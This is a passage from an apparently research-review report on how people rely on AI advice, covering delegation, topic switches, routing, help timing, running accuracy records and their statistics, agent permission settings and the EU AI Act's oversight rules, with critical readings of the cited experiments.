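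Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. If m is the person's current estimate, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is how many earlier answers their starting belief is worth, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one, the correct change is

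(f − m) / (n + t)

Suppose someone starts a new topic believing that the AI is 70% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten of its answers. The AI then gets 3 of the next 10 questions right. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 50%, but someone who lowers it only half as much will still think the AI is 60% accurate. If they are right 55% of the time on their own, they will leave the AI on when they should turn it off.

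Participants acted on these estimates. In the researchers' model, a person who was equally likely to delegate or not would delegate 72% of the time if their estimate of the AI's accuracy rose by 50 points, and about 32% of the time if their confidence in themselves rose by 50 points instead. Designers who add topic switches therefore also need to help people learn how well the AI does on each topic, for example with a record of its results.

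### Teaching people when to rely on the AI

Training can give people some of this knowledge before they start. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had crowdworkers practise answering questions that required combining facts from several passages. The practice questions were selected to show where an AI did well and badly. Workers who drew the right lessons performed better afterwards, but not everyone drew them. The more successful learners may also have been better at the task to begin with.

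Mozannar and other colleagues later automated the lessons, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people's expectations of the AI are wrong. A language model then describes each group, and new users practise on examples from it. A lesson might explain that the AI misses traffic lights in photographs taken at night. In tests on recognising objects and answering questions, the researchers found that these lessons could make human-AI teams more accurate.

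Lessons of this kind could also improve topic switches, because the questions the AI answers well or poorly may not fall neatly into ordinary topics. For example, the AI may answer questions about composers very well but questions about how a tune sounds poorly. Turning it off for all of music would then remove good answers along with bad ones. But the lessons require data on how both people and the AI perform, and they go out of date when the AI changes.

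General knowledge of AI may also help. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites a study in which people who knew more about AI delegated more consistently with their own assessments. This consistency is useful only if the assessments are accurate. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly expected more of the assistant before they had seen any of its answers.

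### Letting software choose who answers

When people cannot tell which cases to hand over, software can decide for them. In a method called learning to defer, designers train a model to answer some cases and pass the rest to people, based partly on where people are strong and weak. Unlike the rule that Fügener and colleagues used, this method can let the AI answer a case when its confidence is low if people do even worse on similar cases.

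Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of being right on each of two X-rays, while a doctor has a 90% chance on the first and a 50% chance on the second. A rule based only on the AI's confidence treats the two X-rays alike, but a model that has learned the doctor's strengths sends the doctor only the first. The model needs examples of the doctor's past decisions to do this, and it cannot fully account for information that only the doctor has.

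Routing has worked in breast cancer screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported early results from a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and only those with the highest risk scores to two. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.1 under normal screening, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so routing alone may not explain the extra detections. A radiologist still read every scan, so a routing mistake was less dangerous than it would have been if the AI had decided some cases alone.

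Routing also takes the decision away from the person who may be responsible for it. As a compromise, the software could propose who should handle each case and let the person change the assignment. But if people override these proposals as poorly as they delegate, the compromise will lose some of the gain from routing.

### Should help arrive on request or automatically?

Users can also control when an AI steps in during a task. A help button is simple, but it works only if people notice they need help and are willing to ask. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on online surveys, where often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications.

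Liu and colleagues built a system that offers help without being asked. It uses mouse movements and tiny changes in sweating to estimate when someone is struggling with a question, and a language model then offers an explanation. In an experiment with 32 people answering factual questions, accuracy was 62% when help came at the estimated moments of need, compared with 41% when it was poorly timed. The system missed 23% of the moments when people needed help, compared with 51% with poor timing.

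The experiment shows that timing matters, but it didn't test whether sensors are better than a button, because no group could ask for help when they wanted it. One comparison condition was also designed to offer help at the wrong moments, which few products would do on purpose. A company that used this method would have to monitor its employees' bodies, which many of them might reasonably refuse.

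*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared help requested with a button to automatic help. The 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles where they had to clear a path for a red car. One group pressed a button when they wanted the AI to make some moves. Before each puzzle, another group chose how long the AI should wait, and it stepped in if they did nothing for that long. A third group had no AI.

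Participants did about equally well with the button and the timer. On puzzles where they used help, they used similar amounts, about 24 moves per puzzle with the button and 21 with the timer. But people with the timer had a more positive view of the AI. They may have liked not having to decide when to ask for help, though they had chosen the timer's waiting time themselves.

The AI did not save participants money. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents per AI move. Their bonus depended on what was left. Since each AI move also took up to a second, it was worth buying only if it saved the person about six seconds. People without the AI ended with significantly more money than those with the timer, and all three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. Many participants therefore seem to have paid for help they did not need.

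The AI's moves were always the best available, so the experiment could not show whether a button or a timer makes people more likely to accept bad help. It also had only 22 people per group, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

Whether people benefit from choosing when to ask for help may depend on how much they know. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week randomised trials in physics classes with 387 high-school students. In one trial, students had to use a system that recommended material for them, while in the other they decided when to ask for AI help.

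Low-achieving students improved by 0.67 standard deviations when the compulsory system gave them AI-written hints. High achievers did not improve with it, and their ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48. With help on request, high achievers improved by 0.38 without losing autonomy, while autonomy fell by 0.38 among lower achievers. Stronger students may be better at recognising what they need, which would explain this pattern. However, students did not choose between the two systems, and the researchers tested each system in a separate trial. They also split each trial into smaller groups by ability, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

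Many people want something between full control and none. Wu and colleagues interviewed 15 beginner programmers about an ideal help tool. Eight wanted to make the decisions themselves with recommendations from the system, and three wanted full control. Six of ten instructors preferred a system that decides but lets students override it, partly because too many choices could overwhelm beginners. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a design workshop with 18 students for *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* and also found a tension between support that adapts to students and students' control over it. These studies recorded what people want and don't show which arrangement helps them learn.

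### Better decisions, or only more satisfied users?

Even a little control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that was imperfect but predicted scores better than most of them did. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points.

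People who could adjust the model also made better predictions, mainly because more of them used it. They chose the model about as often when they could adjust it by up to 2 points as when they could adjust it by up to 10. A small amount of control can therefore reduce under-reliance when the AI is better than its users, but it could lead them to follow bad advice when the AI is worse.

Controls can also please people even when they don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

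A company that tests a topic switch by asking users whether they like it could therefore get a positive result even if the switch does nothing. A better test would randomly assign users to a working switch, a fixed setting or the setting that best fits past data, then compare how often their final answers are right. If the working switch does no better than the fixed setting, people may still want it, but the company should not claim that it improves decisions.

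### Switches in current products

Coding assistants offer one of the closest equivalents to a topic switch. GitHub Copilot users can turn its suggestions on or off for each programming language in the editor Visual Studio Code. A programmer might keep them for Python but turn them off for a rare language in which they are often wrong. The setting is useful because the editor always identifies the language of a file. A chatbot with a topic switch would first have to classify a question about Chopin's tuberculosis as music or medicine.

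Browsers usually let people control AI by feature. In early 2026, Mozilla introduced settings in Firefox that let people block all of the browser's AI features or manage individual ones, including translation, link previews and a sidebar chatbot. Someone can keep translation and remove the chatbot, but cannot allow the chatbot for recipes and block it for medical questions. Such settings mainly let people avoid features they don't want, much like the privacy controls in the older design guidelines.

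AI agents, which can edit files and run commands, often ask for permission before each action, which is level 5 on the scale of automation. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the actions may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove over-reliance. But people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them and miss a rare harmful one.

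Experienced users often stop approving actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The data do not show whether they caught more mistakes this way, and this approach works only for actions that people can undo.

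Permission rules can limit the number of approval requests while leaving the user in control of risky actions. A user can let an agent read files freely, require approval before it changes them, and forbid it to delete anything. To set these rules, users only need to know which mistakes would be serious, whereas a topic switch requires them to know where the AI is accurate. People can often judge how serious a mistake would be better than they can judge their own chances of being right.

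### The legal right not to use the AI

The EU's AI Act will require some systems to leave people this choice. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit, so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

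These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 protects the choice in an individual case but does not require controls for turning the AI on or off by topic. It also cannot ensure that people choose well. A recruiter who can ignore an AI's ranking still needs to know which applicants it tends to rank wrongly, and needs enough time to read their applications. If an employer requires a written reason for overriding the AI but not for following it, the recruiter still has the choice that the law requires, but has a strong incentive to follow the AI.

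## Does a record of past successes and failures improve reliance?

A recruiter who may overrule an AI's ranking of job applicants needs to know which applicants it tends to rank wrongly. Gor and colleagues propose collaboration feedback, a running record that would show users this kind of pattern as they work. In a quiz, for example, it might show "AI helped on 8/10 science questions". Stating one overall accuracy figure before the work starts is simpler, but it doesn't help a quiz player decide when to mute the AI. An AI described as 75% accurate may be right on 95% of science questions and 55% of music questions.

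No team in the tournament had such a display, though teams seemed to use their AIs better in later rounds. Other researchers have either told people how an AI does on particular kinds of cases or shown them a running score across all cases. None of the experiments below did both, so the evidence for the full proposal is indirect.

### What should "helped" mean?

"Helped" could refer to several different counts. In this report's first example, where a person answered 100 questions with an AI's advice, the same results give five possible scores.

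| What the display counts | Score |
|---|---|
| The AI was right | 70 of 100 |
| The AI was right where the user's first answer was wrong | 30 of 50 |
| The AI was right where only one of them was right | 30 of 40 |
| The user replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one | 21 of 100 |
| The same, minus right answers the user gave up | 19 of 100 |

A user deciding whether to let the AI answer alone should compare its 70 correct answers with their own 50. A user who has already answered and sees that the AI disagrees needs the third count, which shows that when only one of them is right, it is the AI three times out of four.

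The last two counts depend on the user's behaviour as well as the AI's ability. Someone who always kept their own answers would see "AI helped on 0 of 100 questions" even with the same AI, which would encourage them to keep refusing good advice. A designer who wants to reduce under-reliance should therefore count the AI's correct answers rather than the answers the user accepted. The second and third counts also require the software to record the user's answer before showing the AI's, which adds a step to every question.

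### How much can ten questions show?

Eight right answers out of ten is weak evidence about an AI's accuracy. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. For k right answers out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If an AI has answered 8 of 10 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. For 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. A player who gets 60% of science questions right can't tell from "8 of 10" whether the AI is better than they are. At the same success rate, it takes about 25 questions for the lower limit to pass 60%. A tournament game had at most 60 bonus questions, so a display with six topics would have had an average of at most ten questions per topic.

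Splitting the record by topic also creates false warnings. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on each of eight topics and has answered ten questions on each. There is about a 64% chance that at least one topic will show six or fewer right answers. A user might turn the AI off for that topic for no good reason. If the AI then stops answering, the misleading score will never change. The software could avoid this by continuing to score the AI's answers in the background.

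### Borrowing evidence from other topics

A designer can make small records more reliable by pooling, which moves each topic's score towards the AI's overall accuracy. A simple formula is

estimate = (k + m × μ) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of right answers out of n on the topic, μ is the overall accuracy, and m is the weight given to the overall accuracy, measured in questions. If an AI is 80% accurate overall and has 5 right answers out of 10 on music, then with m = 20 its estimated accuracy on music is 70%. If it later has 50 right answers out of 100, the estimate falls to 55%, because there is now much more evidence about music.

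The right m depends on how much the AI's true accuracy varies between topics. If s is the standard deviation of those accuracies, a reasonable choice is

m = μ(1 − μ)/s² − 1

When accuracy varies across topics by about 9 percentage points around 80%, m is about 19. When it varies by 20 points, m is 3, and the estimated accuracy on a topic after 5 correct answers out of 10 is 57%. Pooling therefore helps most when an AI is about equally accurate on every topic, and a topic record is most useful when accuracy differs widely between topics.

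A company can also pool results from many users. It could then show new users how accurate an AI is on music questions before they ask one. Pooled results don't measure a new user's own accuracy, which the user needs to compare with the AI's.

### When nobody learns the right answer

A quiz moderator reveals the right answer within seconds, but in many jobs nobody does. U.S. courts, for example, issue millions of default judgments a year, in which the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, so there is rarely anyone to point out a mistake.

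In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which that court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. A record based on the court's own decisions would have shown none of these mistakes. To find them, three trained law students each spent about 14 minutes on every case, or roughly 130 hours in total.

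Checking a random sample of an AI's answers gives a more accurate record than counting the answers users accept or only those they choose to check. Counting every accepted answer as a success takes less work, but it rewards over-reliance. A user who accepts all 100 answers from an AI that is right on 70 would see a perfect record. Counting only the answers users choose to check can understate the AI's accuracy. If they check the 40 most doubtful answers and find 15 right, the record shows 38% accuracy, far below the true 70%.

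Because major defects are rare, a display for court staff would have to report missed defects separately from overall accuracy and state when there are too few cases to judge. If 4% of cases have a major defect, the 168 cases that Worledge and colleagues set aside to evaluate their AI would include about seven. An AI that never flagged a defect would still be right about 96% of the time. If an AI caught six of the seven, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 49% to 97%. For two of the seven legal requirements, the reviewers found no defective cases, so this sample could not show whether an AI would catch one.

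### What does one overall accuracy figure do?

An early set of experiments, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), compared the accuracy people were told with the accuracy they observed. Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on the observed accuracy. People who form an opinion of an AI from its stated accuracy can therefore revise it, but only if they find out how the AI performs.

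A more recent experiment suggests that a stated figure can make people follow an AI more without making them more selective about when to follow it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 American adults to judge from facts such as age and education whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 80% of the cases.

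Telling participants the 80% figure raised the odds that they followed the AI by about a third, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The increase for wrong answers was not statistically significant, because each person saw only eight of them. Participants' accuracy was almost the same with the figure (79.6%) as without it (79.0%).

### Telling people how the AI does on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues also tested a more specific record. They trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for each group. A participant might see "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" beside the overall 80%. Other participants saw the AI's confidence in each prediction instead.

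| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |

Participants who saw the record for similar people did significantly better than those without an AI. But the researchers recruited the group without an AI separately, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. It is fairer to compare them with participants who saw only the prediction. The difference between those two groups was 2.5 percentage points, about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

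The record had a clearer effect on which answers people accepted. The odds of following a correct answer were more than twice as high for participants who saw the record as for those who saw only the prediction. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the record gave a useful warning for half of the AI's errors and was misleadingly high for the other half. The warnings reduced the odds of following a wrong answer by 45%, and the misleading figures raised them by 88%. Across all the errors, the odds did not change significantly.

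Behzad and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the record helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than the AI's confidence did. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and the group shown the AI's confidence had the higher score. They had also picked cases in which the record's figure and the AI's confidence were either both above 80% or both below it, so the experiment can't show what a record adds when it contradicts the AI's confidence, which is when a user would need it most.

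### Pointing out an AI's weak spots

A record may be more useful if it names a weakness that people can recognise. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". In the study, 225 online workers were asked to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. They judged 30 items with no AI, with an AI, or with an AI and these descriptions.

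The researchers simulated an AI with known weak spots. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak spot and one of five in another. For the reviews, the weak spots were short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared only on items in the weak spots.

People who saw the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without an AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone scored about 90%. Compared with people who had the AI but no descriptions, they were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The gains on birds and reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues cite from this experiment seem to come from the groups that saw the descriptions, and so to combine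 the effects of the AI and the descriptions.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without an AI, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. Someone who knows that the AI mixes up red-headed and red-bellied woodpeckers can look at the bird's head and decide for themselves.

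The reviews were different because most people can't tell a fake review by reading it. When they learned that the AI was probably wrong, they had no better judgement of their own to use. They could still have benefited by reversing its answer. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on one of five reviews of a certain kind, the opposite answer is right on four. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it in both weak spots would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. People with the descriptions scored about 69%, less than the AI's own 73%, so few of them can have used this rule consistently. Many people similarly failed to learn a reversed confidence scale in the experiment with coloured dots.

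A display could therefore accompany a low success rate with advice, such as choosing the opposite answer in a two-choice task or what to check in a task with many possible answers. Cabrera and colleagues similarly recommend that descriptions include how to override the AI as well as when.

### A running score for the AI and the user

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested a display closer to collaboration feedback. They asked 108 people which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, and then one of six aids. One aid was a chart of how many answers the AI and the participant had got right and wrong so far.

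The paper's abstract lists this chart among the aids that significantly improved accuracy, but the results section gives a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants with the chart also got slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, though this could be due to chance. Only 18 people used each aid, and the chart did not separate one kind of meal from another. A table shows that trust fell significantly in the group with the chart, but the text attributes that fall to a group that answered reflective questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against running records.

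Displaying confidence scores significantly improved accuracy in the same experiment, but that result is also in doubt because the display may have hinted at the answer. It included an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right, which GPT-4o produced from their earlier choices. The researchers gave GPT-4o the correct meal when requesting this estimate.

The overall counts show how much a better record could help. Across all six groups, the AI was right on 78% of the pairs and participants' first choices were right on 65%. When the two disagreed, the AI was right in 481 of 684 cases (70%), but participants switched to its choice in only 294. Their accuracy after seeing the AI's choice was 68%. If they had switched every time, they would have matched the AI's 78%. The chart showed only overall scores. A display that reported results on disagreements, such as "when you and the AI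 differed, it was right 7 times out of 10", would have directly addressed the decision of whether to switch.

### Comparing the AI's strengths with the user's

Gor and colleagues' principle of expert adoption requires more than a record of past successes and failures. To point out where the AI is strong and the user is weak, an interface must estimate how likely each is to be right. Asking users how confident they are may not be enough, because *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) reports a small preliminary study in which people's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

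They estimated it from past decisions instead. Participants predicted whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Software turned each participant's answers into a set of rules, such as a minimum level of education for a high income, and participants corrected any rules that did not match their thinking. For a new case, the software found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked how many the participant's rules would get right. The estimate is

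P(user right) = average of [w × r + (1 − w) × 0.5]

where r is 1 if the rules give the right answer on a similar case and 0 if they don't. The weight w is 2/(2 + d), and d measures how different the old case is from the new one. Distant cases therefore pull the estimate towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing. If the rules are right on seven of ten cases and each has d = 0.5, then w is 0.8 and the estimate is 66%.

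In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated at 0.48 with their actual accuracy. When only the person or the AI was right, comparing the two estimates identified which one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule based only on whether the AI's confidence passed 70%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right on 70% of the cases. One group saw both estimates. For a second group, the software showed the AI's answer immediately when the AI was more likely to be right, and otherwise asked participants to answer first. For a third, it showed the AI's explanation but hid its answer when the participant was more likely to be right.

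| Display | Final accuracy | p-value against AI confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | |
| AI confidence alone | 72.0% | |
| Both estimates | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Changing who answers first | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Sometimes hiding the AI's answer | 75.4% | 0.078 |

The measured gains are small. The largest is less than one extra right answer in 20, and only one of the three is statistically significant. All participants also saw the same 20 cases, so the evidence on how they handled the AI's wrong advice comes from only six questions.

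The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong advice. When the AI was right, people with the new displays agreed with it about as often as people who saw only its confidence. The experiment therefore supports comparing the user's ability with the AI's, but not the claim that this persuades people to accept more good advice.

Some participants also disliked being assessed. Of the 59 who saw both estimates, 14 doubted that software could judge their ability, and 15 ignored the numbers. These participants were not specialists in predicting incomes, and a surgeon or judge with years of experience might be even less willing to accept a low estimate based on 20 earlier cases.

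### Do experts mostly refuse good advice?

Expert adoption assumes that skilled people mainly under-rely on AI. Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not always improve their assessments. In the 2024 trial described at the start of this report, physicians with access to a language model did much worse than the model alone. Some must have missed or rejected good answers, though others may not have asked the model the right questions.

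The clinicians mentioned earlier who received systematically biased AI advice made the opposite error. They became less accurate, so they must often have followed advice they should have refused. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from the AI's accuracy. An accurate AI gives experts many chances to refuse good advice and few to accept bad advice, while an inaccurate one does the reverse.

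Suppose an expert working alone is right on 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the expert is wrong and the AI is right, the expert rejects its advice 30% of the time. When the expert is right and the AI is wrong, the expert accepts its advice 30% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Under-reliance errors in 1,000 cases | Over-reliance errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
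| 90% | 54 | 24 |
| 60% | 36 | 96 |

The expert behaves identically in both rows, but seems to under-rely on the accurate AI and over-rely on the poor one. A count of errors therefore can't show that experts generally tend to refuse advice. Non-experts also refuse good advice. In the study by Chen and colleagues, which excluded people with medical expertise in diabetes, participants kept a wrong choice in 58% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them, and gave up a right choice in 46% of the cases where the AI contradicted them.

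In law, Worledge and colleagues tested whether an AI could help with the default judgments they had audited. Their AI checks a case against seven legal requirements and recommends whether each is met. It cites quotes and tables from the court documents, which average 55 pages per case. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewing cases were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster with the AI than without it.

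The AI helped most with requirements that involved long searches through the documents, where it reduced errors by up to 62%. The court's own attorneys have only about four minutes per case, so searching is probably where they are weak and an AI is strong. The interface helps by showing reviewers the passage and letting them decide whether it meets the requirement, without telling them that they are bad at searching.

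This trial is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether legal experts more often accept bad recommendations or reject good ones. Average accuracy can rise because reviewers accept more good recommendations, even if they also accept more bad ones. The participants were also students with more time than court staff. An attorney with four minutes might be more tempted to accept a recommendation without opening the cited page.

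### Do prompts to accept advice also increase over-reliance?

A message such as "the AI is strong on this topic" could make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) provide figures on this risk in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predict whether each company's share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants first made their own prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and its stated accuracy, which the researchers randomly set to 51% or 80%.

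When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its prediction 27% of the time when its stated accuracy was 51% and 36% of the time when it was 80%. Their own confidence affected switching more than the AI's stated accuracy did. The table shows how often they switched.

| Confidence in their own prediction | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
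| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Confident people rejected most of the AI's good advice, which is consistent with the principle of expert adoption. Unsure people also used the advice poorly, switching about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Takayanagi and colleagues claim that shaping people's confidence can improve team performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative difference between the switching rates in the table (41.2% is 47.6% higher than 27.9%), not a measured gain in accuracy. To achieve that improvement without causing more over-reliance, software would have to lower people's confidence only when the AI was right and raise it only when the AI was wrong, which would require having the correct answer already.

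The researchers did take two steps towards such a system. Simple models predicted with 67% accuracy whether a person's confidence would be high or low. People were also more confident after reading summaries with positive or negative wording than after neral ones, although confidence was only weakly correlated with the strength of the wording (0.22). The researchers suggest changing the wording to shape confidence, which is ethically problematic because investors expect a company summary to inform them, not to make them doubt themselves. Showing users a record of the AI's results is more honest, because they can see the evidence and judge it for themselves.

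A realistic prompt would lower people's confidence without knowing who was right. Suppose it made confident people behave like the unsure people in the table. They would accept right advice 13.3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 22.3 points more often. If x is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, the prompt improves accuracy only when

13.3 × x > 22.3 × (1 − x)

or when x is above about 63%. The true threshold could be different, because the researchers did not assign people to be confident or unsure, and the unsure ones may have faced harder summaries. But any prompt that increases acceptance of both right and wrong advice has a threshold of this kind.

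Applying this rule requires the AI's success rate when it disagrees with the user, not its overall accuracy. In this report's first example, the AI was right in 30 of 40 such cases, or 75%, which is above the threshold. But the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%, so even 40 disagreements are not quite enough to be confident that the prompt would help. A new user may take months to reach that many on one topic. Until then, a designer could show the score and the number of cases behind it without urging the user to follow the AI.
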